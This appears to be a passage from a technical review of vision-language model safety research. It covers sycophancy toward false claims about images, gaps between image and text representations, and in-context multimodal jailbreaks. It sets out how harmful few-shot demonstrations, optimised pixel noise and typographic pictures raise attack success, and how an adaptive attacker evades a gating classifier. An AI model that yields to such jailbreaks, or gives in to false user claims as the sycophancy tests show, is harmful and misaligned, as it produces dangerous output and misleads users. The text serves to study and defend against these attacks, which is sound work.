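$$\hat{\mathbf{W}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{W}} \; \|\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}\mathbf{W}\|_F^2 + \alpha \|\mathbf{W}\|_F^2$$

$\mathbf{X}$ holds the encoder's vectors, $\mathbf{Y}$ the measured responses and $\mathbf{W}$ the weights. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, with $\alpha$ setting how strongly, so that the formula does not simply memorise the photographs. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the photographs and used the rest to calculate a brain alignment score:

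$$B = \operatorname{mean}_{s}\big[\operatorname{mean}_{v}\,(r_{s,v})\big]$$

Here $r_{s,v}$ is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses of voxel $v$ in person $s$. The score averages these correlations over each person's voxels, then over the eight people. With only two people, whose voxels averaged 0.5 and 0.3, the score would be 0.4.

The 12 encoders scored between 0.351 and 0.416. The researchers also scored six groups of brain areas separately. The most important group here is early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges and to their position. The paper labels this group V1–V3, although it also includes a later area, hV4.

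### Persuading models to accept false claims

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. To measure it, the researchers wrote 6,400 prompts with the help of a language model and gave them to all 12 models, for 76,800 tests in total. Each prompt paired a photograph with a false claim about it, such as a wrong name for an object, a wrong description, a wrong count, a denial that a visible object was there, or a falsehood attributed to an authority.

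For example, a user might show a photograph of a bicycle and say that it contains no bicycle. If the model disagreed, the user pressed harder in a second message. The table shows how often each model agreed with the first message and how often it had agreed by the end.

| Model | Early visual score | Agreed at first | Agreed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.350 | 0.03% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.340 | 7.8% | 8.5% |
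| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.338 | 3.9% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.316 | 4.5% | 42.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.356 | 9.6% | 60.2% |
| Idefics2-8B | 0.302 | 15.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.362 | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.308 | 80.7% | 94.7% |
| LFM2-VL-1.6B | 0.324 | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| LFM2-VL-450M | 0.332 | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.329 | 88.6% | 98.6% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 0.273 | 82.3% | 99.5% |

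The names follow the checkpoints listed in the paper's appendix. Its main tables call the Gemma model "1B" and the smaller LFM2 model "8B".

Overall brain alignment had no clear relationship with sycophancy (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). The correlation was stronger for early visual cortex:

| Brain areas | Correlation with sycophancy | 95% interval | One-tailed permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | −0.441 | −0.740 to −0.031 | 0.071 |
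| Visual processing streams | −0.244 | −0.622 to 0.175 | 0.232 |
| Areas for places | −0.178 | −0.626 to 0.332 | 0.316 |
| Areas for faces | −0.111 | −0.538 to 0.337 | 0.403 |
| Areas for bodies | −0.069 | −0.566 to 0.436 | 0.456 |
| Areas for words | −0.064 | −0.531 to 0.432 | 0.458 |

Shah and colleagues call early visual alignment a reliable predictor of lower sycophancy. They suggest that an encoder which captures edges and positions accurately gives the language model stronger evidence against a false claim.

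### How much 12 models can show

The interval for early visual cortex excludes zero, but the permutation test gives weaker evidence of a correlation. When the researchers shuffled the sycophancy rates among the models 10,000 times, about 7% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as negative as the real one. An ordinary two-sided test on the same correlation gives p of about 0.15. The interval may be too narrow because it comes from resampling only 12 models.

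The researchers also removed each model in turn and recalculated the correlation, which stayed negative all 12 times. They put the probability of this happening by chance below 0.001. That would be right if the 12 results were independent, but any two of these calculations share 10 of their 11 models. The weak correlation for place areas also stayed negative every time, even though its permutation p-value was 0.316.

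Another analysis compared all six groups of brain areas with all five kinds of false claim. One of the 30 correlations, between early visual cortex and denials that an object was there, had a p below 0.05 (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). Thirty tests would produce an average of 1.5 such results by chance. The paper says this result does not survive correction, but gives the threshold as 0.0083 (0.05 divided by six). For 30 tests it should be about 0.0017.

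The way sycophancy was measured is a bigger problem than the statistics. Every claim in the test was false, so a model could get a perfect score by always disagreeing. SmolVLM-500M agreed with only about two of the 6,400 first messages. Such a small model is unlikely to have checked nearly every object, colour and count correctly, so it may have tended to disagree whatever the picture showed. Adding true claims would have shown whether the models were using the pictures.

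Matching rates can be misleading in the same way. The two LFM2 models differ in size and encoder, yet their rates match to a tenth of a percentage point at both stages. BLIP-2, from a different developer, has the same first-stage rate. These models may have responded to the wording of the prompts and ignored the pictures, or the program that sorted replies into "agree" and "disagree" may have classified their replies the same way. The PaliGemma version tested was fine-tuned to write detailed image descriptions, so it is poorly suited to a test that involves arguing with it.

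The five models that agreed with more than 80% of the first messages account for most of the pattern. Among the other seven, the correlation between early visual score and final sycophancy is about −0.05. This gives little reason to think that a more brain-like encoder helps a model resist pressure, although such a split is easy to find after seeing the data.

The explanation about edges and positions also fits the method poorly. Averaging an encoder's output over the whole photograph discards most of the information about where things are, which is much of what early visual cortex represents. The language model receives the separate vectors rather than their average, so the score measures something different from what the model uses.

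Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a good encoder is not enough if the language model is too compliant. Qwen2-VL-2B illustrates this better than their own example, the LFM2 pair. That pair has the highest brain scores after normalisation, but the normalised averages for all the encoder families lie between 0.991 and 0.997, and the pair's original scores are unremarkable. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest early visual score, yet when it had first disagreed, second messages changed its answer 69% of the time. The figure was 0.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had a lower visual score. The researchers attribute the difference to how developers trained the models to follow instructions, which would mean it depends more on the language model's training than on the encoder.

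### A false claim is not a harmful request

If a reader shows the library assistant a novel with a bicycle on its cover and insists that there is no bicycle, a more accurate encoder could help the assistant disagree, because the picture contradicts the reader. If the reader instead asks how the novel ends, nothing on the cover contradicts the request, and the assistant has to decide whether to reveal an ending it already knows. More accurate vision could even help an attack that puts a role-play character or demonstrations in a picture, because the model would read those more clearly too.

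A model that resists sycophancy may not resist jailbreaks, although in both cases a user's words overcome behaviour that developers wanted to preserve. Phi-3.5-vision still rejected about three-quarters of the false claims after a second message, but Shayegani and colleagues found that typed few-shot examples got it to answer 96.5% of harmful requests. The brain-alignment study therefore supports a claim about jailbreaks only by analogy, and its own evidence is weak.

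### Human-like vision and pixel noise

There is more evidence on whether human-like vision protects models against pixel noise. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 image models on 106 benchmarks of brain similarity, human-like behaviour and visual performance. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four noise attacks, changing colour values by at most 1/255.

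Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the weakest noise level and was not significantly related to accuracy at the other two. Some individual benchmarks predicted resistance much better, particularly those that measured brain responses to textures or whether a model identifies objects by shape. With 106 benchmarks and three noise levels, though, some strong correlations could arise by chance.

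Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven models whose first stage was designed to imitate the brain's first visual area, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how well such models resist noise.

Resistance to noise does not reliably imply similarity to human vision either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, created 1,008 images that pairs of noise-resistant classifiers labelled differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Four classifiers, tested on images designed to make them disagree, matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing. Another 17 classifiers, not used to create the images, matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

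More resistant classifiers did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training controls how a model responds to small changes to ordinary photographs, but Reznik and colleagues point out that it does not directly guide how the model responds to other images. Training an image encoder against noise therefore does not necessarily make its vision more like people's, and neither resistance to noise nor similarity to human vision is a measure of whether a vision-language model refuses a harmful request.

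### When a linear map between pictures and text exists

The "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that well-trained models will come to represent the world in equivalent ways, whether they learn from pictures or text. If so, the gap between image and text representations that lets harmful pictures past refusals might shrink as models improve.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that the gap will not close completely. They first ask when a linear map can turn one model's vectors into another's. A linear map multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, so it preserves sums and multiples.

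Let $v_i$ be the first model's vector for concept $i$, and $w_i$ the second model's vector for the same concept. A linear map $T$ with $T(v_i) = w_i$ for every concept exists if and only if, for every set of numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

Any relationship of this kind among the first model's vectors must therefore also hold among the second's. The paper gives an example with four concepts:

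| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

Both models contain the analogy "A is to B as C is to D", because the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. In the first model, D is four times A, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4), but the second model has D at (4, 2). The second coordinate holds information that the first model lacks, such as lighting in a photograph that its caption does not mention.

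A linear map does exist in the other direction. It keeps the first number and drops the second, turning (4, 2) into 4. The direction matters because a map can discard information but cannot recover what is missing. Projectors in vision-language models go from pictures to text.

### How pictures and text differ in practice

If two models give every pair of concepts the same cosine similarity, a linear map between them exists and also preserves distances. To see how far real models are from this, Gideoni and colleagues used photographs $x$ and $y$ and their captions, and calculated

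$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f_1(x)^{\top} f_1(y) - f_2(x)^{\top} f_2(y)\big)^2\Big]}$$

The vectors have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity. $f_1$ might represent the photographs and $f_2$ their captions. In one pair, the photographs had a similarity of 0.96 and the captions 0.44. In another, the photographs had a similarity of −0.06 and the captions, both about small birds, 0.97. The two similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

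| Models compared | Relative gap |
|---|---|
| Two text models from the same family | 1.0 |
| Two image models from the same family | 1.3 |
| An image model and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| An image model and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

The researchers emphasise that the gap between pictures and text is about three times the gap within each type. But the last two rows show much larger gaps, even though they compare within a single type. The measure depends partly on how widely a model's similarities are spread, so a large gap does not necessarily mean that two models differ in which things they treat as alike.

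The researchers also compared text and image models on 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", using pictures they collected of 746 concepts from an existing set of text analogies. Every text model placed the right answer among its 10 nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, while every image model did so less than 45% of the time. Many of the concepts were countries, cities or abstractions such as "unreasonable", which no photograph shows clearly. Pictures and text may likewise match less well for fraud than for weapons.

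Gideoni and colleagues conclude that no linear map preserves the concepts, but their analogy results do not quite establish this for a projector, which maps pictures to text. An analogy that holds in text but not in pictures rules out an exact linear map from text to pictures. One from pictures to text could still exist, as in the reverse direction of the example above.

The number of concepts also matters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result by Kornblith and colleagues that a measure that ignores invertible linear changes cannot distinguish two representations if their vectors have at least as many numbers as there are inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. A common size of image encoder produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a linear map from them could probably fit all 746 concepts exactly. The important test is whether the map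 also works for concepts that were not used to fit it.

The researchers tested this by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on pictures and text with certain concepts removed, such as zebras and umbrellas. The encoder had already learned to recognise these objects from pictures alone, and the language model could describe them. The combined model named them in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when training included them. In much smaller models, removing the concepts lowered the rate from 84.0% to 1.2%, and a more complex projector hardly helped.

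This is the paper's most useful result for safety. Developers often filter harmful material from their training data, so a model might learn about a dangerous object from text and have an encoder that can distinguish it, but never learn to connect the two. The model might then fail to refuse when shown a picture of it. The experiment did not test this, and it deliberately used an encoder with no language training, whereas ordinary LLaVA's CLIP encoder has already learned many such connections.

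### One language model with 37 encoders

To see whether closer matching helps with ordinary visual tasks, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their image encoders. They measured how well each encoder matched the language model with the mutual nearest-neighbour score:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

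$N_k^{\text{image}}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ pictures closest to picture $i$, and $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ captions closest to its caption. If $k$ is 10 and four of the ten nearest pictures have captions among the ten nearest captions, picture $i$ contributes 0.4. The score is the average over all $n$ pictures.

Encoders with higher scores tended to produce models that did better on four tests where vision-language models often fail. These included counting the legs of a three-legged chicken and matching pictures to captions that use similar words but differ in meaning. The score's correlation with results on two tests of visual reasoning was close to zero, so it was not just a sign of a generally better model.

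*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider and deeper models can score as more similar merely because of their size. After correcting for this, image and text models still matched on which items were neighbours, but most of the apparent convergence on global measures disappeared. All 37 encoders have the same architecture, which avoids the problem with size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding that scores with a fixed $k$ fall sharply as the test set grows, so they are hard to compare between studies.

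The 37 models are also less varied than their number suggests. Eleven were encoders from standard training, and the other 26 were versions fine-tuned for tasks such as estimating age or detecting watermarks. Such narrow training could make an encoder worse at representing everyday scenes, which would lower both its match with text and its test scores. The researchers accept that their correlations do not prove better matching would fix the failures.

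None of the tests included harmful requests, because the study's aim was to explain visual mistakes. The same 37 models could still be useful for studying jailbreaks. If matching pictures to text helps refusals transfer, the better-matched models should refuse harmful pictures more often. Their resistance to text-only role-play should depend much less on the encoder.

### How much matching a refusal needs

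A method that relies on matching pictures to text cannot be expected to match them perfectly. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of captioning a plain green picture as "green", which loses the exact shade. They argue that more complex adapters face the same limit, because no adapter can recover information that is missing from its input.

However, a refusal may not need a perfect match. To decline a request about a weapon, the model must detect that the picture shows a weapon, but it doesn't need details such as the lighting. A method such as TGA, which trains a picture's hidden states to resemble its caption's, could therefore discard much of the visual detail and still help. It is less reliable when the caption omits the harmful detail, or when the encoder gives a harmful and a harmless picture nearly the same vector.

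"Closer to text" can also mean different things. Yang and colleagues found that a larger gap correlated with more harmful answers, and they measured the gap by comparing the average and spread of all the image vectors with those of the text vectors. At the language model's input, shuffling the captions among the pictures would leave that measure unchanged but sharply lower the nearest-neighbour score, which depends on which picture belongs with which caption. A defence could therefore move image vectors into the region that text occupies without making individual pictures mean the same as their captions.

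Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA's image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. The gap was already present after the first stage of training, and its size at that stage had a correlation of 0.78 with later harmful answers. Like their other correlation, this one is based on about five models.

Partial similarity also appears to be enough for some safety methods. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions computed from text alone also work on inputs with pictures in several models. But some of the differences between pictures and text may lie along the refusal direction whether or not the picture is harmful, so strengthening that direction can make a model refuse harmless pictures too.

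## In-context jailbreaks with images, 2025 to 2026

In an in-context jailbreak of a vision-language model, the attacker can attach a picture to each example in the prompt. Xu and colleagues reported one set of in-context results for TGA, their method of matching pictures to captions, but did not describe the examples. Two later studies varied the examples.

### One picture and a few typed examples

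*Innocence in the Crossfire* (Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty, 2025) measured how three additions to a prompt change a model's answers: a one-line description of the attached picture, a few example questions and answers, and a positive opening phrase for the model to continue. The study used 100 harmful questions, which three annotators had rated the most toxic of 200 from a public dataset. Each question came with an ordinary photograph of an animal or flower, a photograph of something like firearms or bloodshed, or a hateful meme.

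An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of 13 refusal phrases and Llama Guard marked it unsafe. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three kinds of picture.

| Added to the question and picture | LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna) | LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0 | 9.7 | 24.7 |
| Positive opening | 39.0 | 5.7 | 35.0 |
| Description of the picture | 42.7 | 10.7 | 40.0 |
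| Examples that match the picture | 49.3 | 12.7 | 28.0 |
| General harmful examples | 65.3 | 3.3 | 35.7 |
| Opening, description and general harmful examples | 67.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

The general harmful examples were unrelated to the picture. In the published one, which is mild, the assistant advises someone to keep a wallet found on the road. As few as three examples had an effect. The examples roughly doubled the share of questions LLaVA-1.5 answered, and the choice of picture then made little difference. The model answered 68% of questions paired with an ordinary photograph, 62% with a harmful one and 66% with a meme, compared with 21%, 39% and 36% without examples.

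The same examples made LLaVA-1.6 less likely to give a harmful answer. On MiniGPT-4, describing the picture had a slightly larger effect than giving examples. Nandi and colleagues conclude that each addition can cause a jailbreak by itself, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little.

In matching examples, the question had the same character as the picture, so a photograph of a red panda came with a harmless question about where red pandas live. Harmless examples with ordinary photographs still raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from 21% to 34%. Perhaps seeing an assistant answer any question makes this model more likely to answer the next one. The effect is not general, since MiniGPT-4's rate fell from 25% to 18% in the same test.

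The researchers also looked at the last token's hidden state in LLaVA-1.5. Harmful and harmless typed questions began to separate at about the third layer, and harmful and harmless pictures at about the 22nd. When they paired harmful questions with either harmful or harmless pictures, the two groups overlapped from the second layer onwards. They take this as a sign that combining text and pictures disrupts the model's ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. However, both groups contained harmful questions, so they would also overlap if the model represented every pair as harmful.

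### A model with two modes

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested demonstrations with pictures and proposed a formula for how their effects add up. They treat a safety-trained model as a mixture of two modes, a safe one and a harmful one:

$$P(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\, P_s(y \mid x) + \lambda\, P_h(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ the answer. $P_h$ and $P_s$ are the probabilities of that answer in the harmful and safe modes, and $\lambda$ is the probability of the harmful mode before the model has seen any demonstrations. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small but not zero.

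Each demonstration then counts as evidence about which mode is active. An example of an assistant complying with a harmful request fits the harmful mode better, so it raises that mode's probability, while an example of a refusal lowers it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. If the probability is written as log-odds, the changes simply add:

$$L(C) = \log\lambda - \log(1-\lambda) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[\log P(d_i \mid h, C_{<i}) - \log P(d_i \mid s, C_{<i})\big], \qquad \Pr(h \mid C) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L(C)}}$$

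$C$ is the full set of $k$ demonstrations, $d_i$ is one of them, and $C_{<i}$ is everything before it. The letters $h$ and $s$ stand for the harmful and safe modes.

The harmful mode does not always produce a harmful answer, and the safe mode sometimes does. If $p_h$ and $p_s$ are the chances of a harmful answer in each mode, the attack's success rate is

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_s + (p_h - p_s)\Pr(h \mid C)$$

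Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02, so the odds of the harmful mode start at 1 to 49 and the log-odds at about −3.89. Each harmful demonstration adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. Let $p_s$ be 0.05 and $p_h$ be 0.8.

| Harmful demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of harmful mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.89 | 0.02 | 6.5% |
| 4 | −1.89 | 0.13 | 14.8% |
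| 8 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 44.5% |
| 12 | 2.11 | 0.89 | 71.9% |

With eight demonstrations, for example, the success rate is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.53, or about 44.5%. The first four demonstrations add only eight percentage points because the harmful mode is still unlikely, and the next four add 30. The rate cannot exceed 80% because that is the chance of a harmful answer when the harmful mode is certain.

### Four predictions

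Zhang and colleagues draw four predictions from an expanded version of the formula:

$$L(C) = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_i \alpha_i - \sum_j \beta_j - \sum_{i<i'} \gamma_{ii'}$$

Each harmful demonstration adds evidence $\alpha_i$, and each safe one subtracts $\beta_j$. The last term, $\gamma_{ii'}$, accounts for overlap between two harmful demonstrations, since a second example of fraud may add little evidence beyond the first. Attacks should therefore succeed more often with more harmful demonstrations, a larger harmful share, stronger demonstrations, or a wider variety of subjects.

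They tested this on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, another open model called Kimi-VL, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The requests covered 13 kinds of prohibited content, and GPT-5 judged the answers. By default, the prompt contained eight demonstrations, all harmful, from four categories of harm. The table gives success rates in per cent for demonstrations with pictures.

| What varied | Values tested | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 |
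|---|---|---|---|
| Number of harmful demonstrations | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 26.33, 49.19, 57.65, 64.98 | 15.79, 33.64, 44.45, 52.23 |
| Harmful share of eight demonstrations | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 27.11, 40.81, 52.37, 57.65 | 16.57, 30.63, 36.24, 44.45 |
| Limit on pixel noise | 8, 16, 32, 64 (out of 255) | 49.13, 57.65, 66.12, 69.83 | 39.93, 44.45, 49.23, 53.65 |
| Categories of harm | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 46.44, 54.67, 57.65, 61.96 | 30.97, 36.75, 44.45, 46.09 |

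The rate of harmful answers rises in every row, and it also rose for the other five models. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers to about one in six requests without demonstrations and to more than half with 12.

Spreading the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation gave similar results. With eight demonstrations, the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B was 52.24%, about five points lower than in a single prompt. The trends were less regular across turns. For example, the rate on Gemini with text demonstrations fell from 36.27% with four to 35.29% with eight.

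In the same tests, four harmful demonstrations raised the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 26.33% to 49.19%. Adding four safe ones lowered it to 40.81%, removing about a third of the increase. In log-odds calculated directly from these rates, each harmful demonstration added about 0.25 and each safe one subtracted about 0.085, so it would take about three safe demonstrations to offset one harmful one.

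These values predict a success rate of 26% for two harmful and six safe demonstrations, close to the measured 27%. For eight harmful demonstrations, they predict 72%, well above the measured 58%. Later demonstrations therefore added less than earlier ones. The formula can account for this through the overlap term or a ceiling on harmful answers, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure either separately.

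### Demonstrations in pictures and in text

With 12 demonstrations, the jailbreak success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B was 64.98% with pictures and 61.66% with text. This small difference was already present without demonstrations, when the rates were 26.33% and 21.49%. The demonstrations raised the rate by 38.7 points with pictures and 40.2 with text.

| Average of seven models | No demonstrations | 12 demonstrations | Increase |
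|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 25.4% | 63.2% | 37.8 points |
| Text | 22.9% | 59.4% | 36.5 points |

This is probably because the answers in the demonstrations are text in both versions. A picture demonstration consists of a picture, a question about it and a written answer, so the text alone can show the model that the assistant complied.

Research on harmless tasks supports this explanation. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) reports that models tend to neglect the pictures in demonstrations and imitate the text patterns. The literature review in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) says researchers disagree about whether current models genuinely learn from these pictures, and cites several studies in which the gains came mainly from text, prompt format, or shortcuts such as copying an earlier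 answer.

Tests that present the same task in text and in pictures also find that models learn less well from picture examples. In *TwinICL* (2026), some models that learned well from text examples did much worse with picture examples. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) reports that models did about equally well on the text and picture versions without examples, but gained less from examples that contained pictures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, however, picture demonstrations were not noticeably weaker than text ones, as they should have been if jailbreaks depended on learning from the pictures.

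A repair of the image pathway that made picture demonstrations no more effective than text ones would therefore lower success rates only a little. With 12 demonstrations, the attack's success rate would fall by about three points on Qwen3-VL-8B, to 61.66%, and from 52.23% to 46.89% on GPT-5.4. These estimates are rough because the text attacks were not exact translations of the picture attacks. A repair could lower the rates further if it made the model refuse harmful pictures that it would answer as text, but that would go beyond making the model treat pictures like text.

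### How strong the evidence is

The predictions are easy to satisfy, because many theories would predict that more harmful examples produce more harmful answers. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to some of the measurements and used it to predict the rest, with a typical error of 3.54 percentage points. This suggests that the success rates are fairly predictable. But the curve was an ordinary logistic regression with one weight each for the number of harmful demonstrations, their share, their strength and their variety. It left out $p_h$, $p_s$ and the overlap term, so its accuracy does not confirm those parts of the theory.

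Other curves might fit equally well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a similar formula for text models and compared it with three that do not assume the model weighs evidence. On seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, the average errors of all four formulas lay between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not significant. The researchers therefore do not claim to have shown that language models weigh evidence as their formula assumes. In small models trained on artificial sequences, however, their formula gave the best predictions from the first 5% of the data.

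Zhang and colleagues recorded Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states under different sets of demonstrations. They found that two clusters described the states better than one, three or four, using a measure that rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters. The result is consistent with a safe mode and a harmful mode, but the hidden states could also form two clusters simply because refusals and full answers are such different text.

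A larger problem is that, by default, each demonstration picture also contained noise of up to 16/255, optimised to help the jailbreak. The final request was altered in the same way, even in the tests with no demonstrations, so the 26.33% starting rate is not the rate for an ordinary harmful request. Each added demonstration brings both an example of compliance and a noisy picture, and the results don't show how much each contributes. The researchers report no test with clean demonstrations and a clean request.

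One comparison partly separates the effect of the answers from that of the pixels. Adding five safe answers paired with optimised pictures lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.65% to 38.10%. If those pictures carried the same kind of noise as the attacks, the answers must matter as well as the pixels.

The strength test has a related problem. In the theory, a strong demonstration clearly fits the harmful mode, but the experiment varied the amount of noise rather than how harmful the example was. The researchers could not optimise noise on GPT-5.4, so they reused pictures made on MiniGPT-4. Raising the noise limit from 8/255 to 64/255 increased the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 39.93% to 53.65%, which is surprising because Schaeffer and colleagues had found that optimised pictures hardly ever transfer between unrelated models. The text attacks shifted the vectors of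 the words, and it is unclear how such a shift could reach a commercial service that accepts only typed text.

Some of the published standard deviations also look wrong. For all seven models, the value for the picture test with no demonstrations matches the value for the test with 25% harmful demonstrations to two decimal places. Separate experiments would almost never produce this. The researchers may have copied the values between tables by mistake, but the match is still a reason not to rely on small differences.

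Prompt length could be another explanation. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested text models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples and found that length mattered more than the number of examples. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, or better, and even meaningless filler text made attacks succeed more often. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also found that examples on many subjects worked no better than examples on one.

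These results challenge the idea that each example adds evidence for harmful behaviour. But in their main tests, Kim and colleagues used an instruction that gave the models a secret role, and the models resisted much better when given a safe instruction. So the filler may have weakened the models' resistance to role-play rather than caused the jailbreak by itself.

Length also cannot easily explain why the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B doubled as the share of harmful demonstrations rose from 25% to 100%, because every prompt in that test contained eight demonstrations. The two studies may have used different kinds of safe example. Kim and colleagues' harmless examples showed an assistant answering ordinary questions, which is still a pattern of compliance. Zhang and colleagues describe safe demonstrations as ones that reinforce safe behaviour, such as refusals. An example of refusal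 should make a harmful answer less likely, while an example of harmless help might make one slightly more likely, as it seemed to on LLaVA-1.5.

### Adding safe examples when a request looks risky

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to design a defence that adds safe demonstrations, which subtract from the log-odds. Reducing $\lambda$ instead would require retraining, and limiting the number of demonstrations would stop users from teaching the model legitimate tasks.

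Doing this for every prompt had a cost. Eight safe demonstrations lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary visual tests from 72.1 to 70.4. The researchers therefore built a gate that adds them only when a request looks risky. A separate classifier, built on CLIP, gives each prompt a harmfulness score $u$ between 0 and 1, which the gate compares with a lower threshold $\tau_\ell$ and an upper one $\tau_u$:

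| Score | What the defence does |
|---|---|
| $u < \tau_\ell$ | Passes the prompt to the model unchanged |
| $\tau_\ell \le u \le \tau_u$ | Adds five safe demonstrations just before the final request |
| $u > \tau_u$ | Refuses |

The researchers chose the thresholds by training, with the model and classifier frozen. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}$$

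$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}$ is low when the model answers harmless questions correctly, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}$ is low when it answers harmful ones safely, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. The paper sets $\mu$ to 0.7. Raising it to 1.0 lowered the attack success rate by another two points but also reduced the ordinary score from 71.5 to 70.1.

The next table gives attack success rates in per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B with picture demonstrations. The test sets are SafetyBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The requests in the earlier tests came from SafetyBench.

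| Defence | SafetyBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.65 | 57.11 | 59.19 | 72.1 |
| Examples of refusals | 42.99 | 48.15 | 50.05 | 71.6 |
| Safe demonstrations in every prompt | 38.10 | 43.08 | 45.43 | 70.3 |
| AdaShield (written safety instructions) | 36.38 | 40.82 | 43.26 | 70.8 |
| ECSO (a caption replaces the picture) | 31.31 | 35.21 | 37.74 | 69.7 |
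| Gated safe demonstrations | 25.61 | 29.32 | 33.03 | 71.5 |

The gated defence more than halved the jailbreak success rate on SafetyBench and lowered ordinary performance by 0.6 points. It worked almost equally well on text demonstrations, where the rate fell from 53.08% to 24.39%. The defence does not change the model's image pathway, so developers can reduce in-context image jailbreaks without representation alignment.

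On harmful prompts with pictures, the gate added demonstrations 75% of the time and refused 25% of the time. The attack success rate was 46.79% with only refusals and 34.89% with only demonstrations, so most of the benefit came from the demonstrations.

The ordinary tests do not measure how often the defence refuses harmless questions that sound harmful. The classifier flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs at its standard setting, but it was trained on harmful questions written by GPT-5 and everyday questions about photographs, so it may partly be detecting the difference in style.

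In a separate test, the researchers simulated an attacker who knows about the classifier, optimising inputs to lower the harmfulness score while keeping the jailbreak effective. As they allowed larger changes to the inputs, the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 25.61% to 46.80%, so the defence lost about two-thirds of its benefit. A classifier made more resistant to such changes reduced the rate to 40.79%.

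The defence was also tested on FigStep, which writes the harmful request in the picture and needs no optimised noise:

| Model | No defence | AdaShield | Gated safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28.0% | 15.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 11.5% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 5.8% |

The defence helps against readable content as well as noise, but on the two larger Qwen models it was barely better than AdaShield's written instructions. FigStep doesn't use a character or demonstrations, so this test does not show whether the defence would stop a role-play jailbreak.

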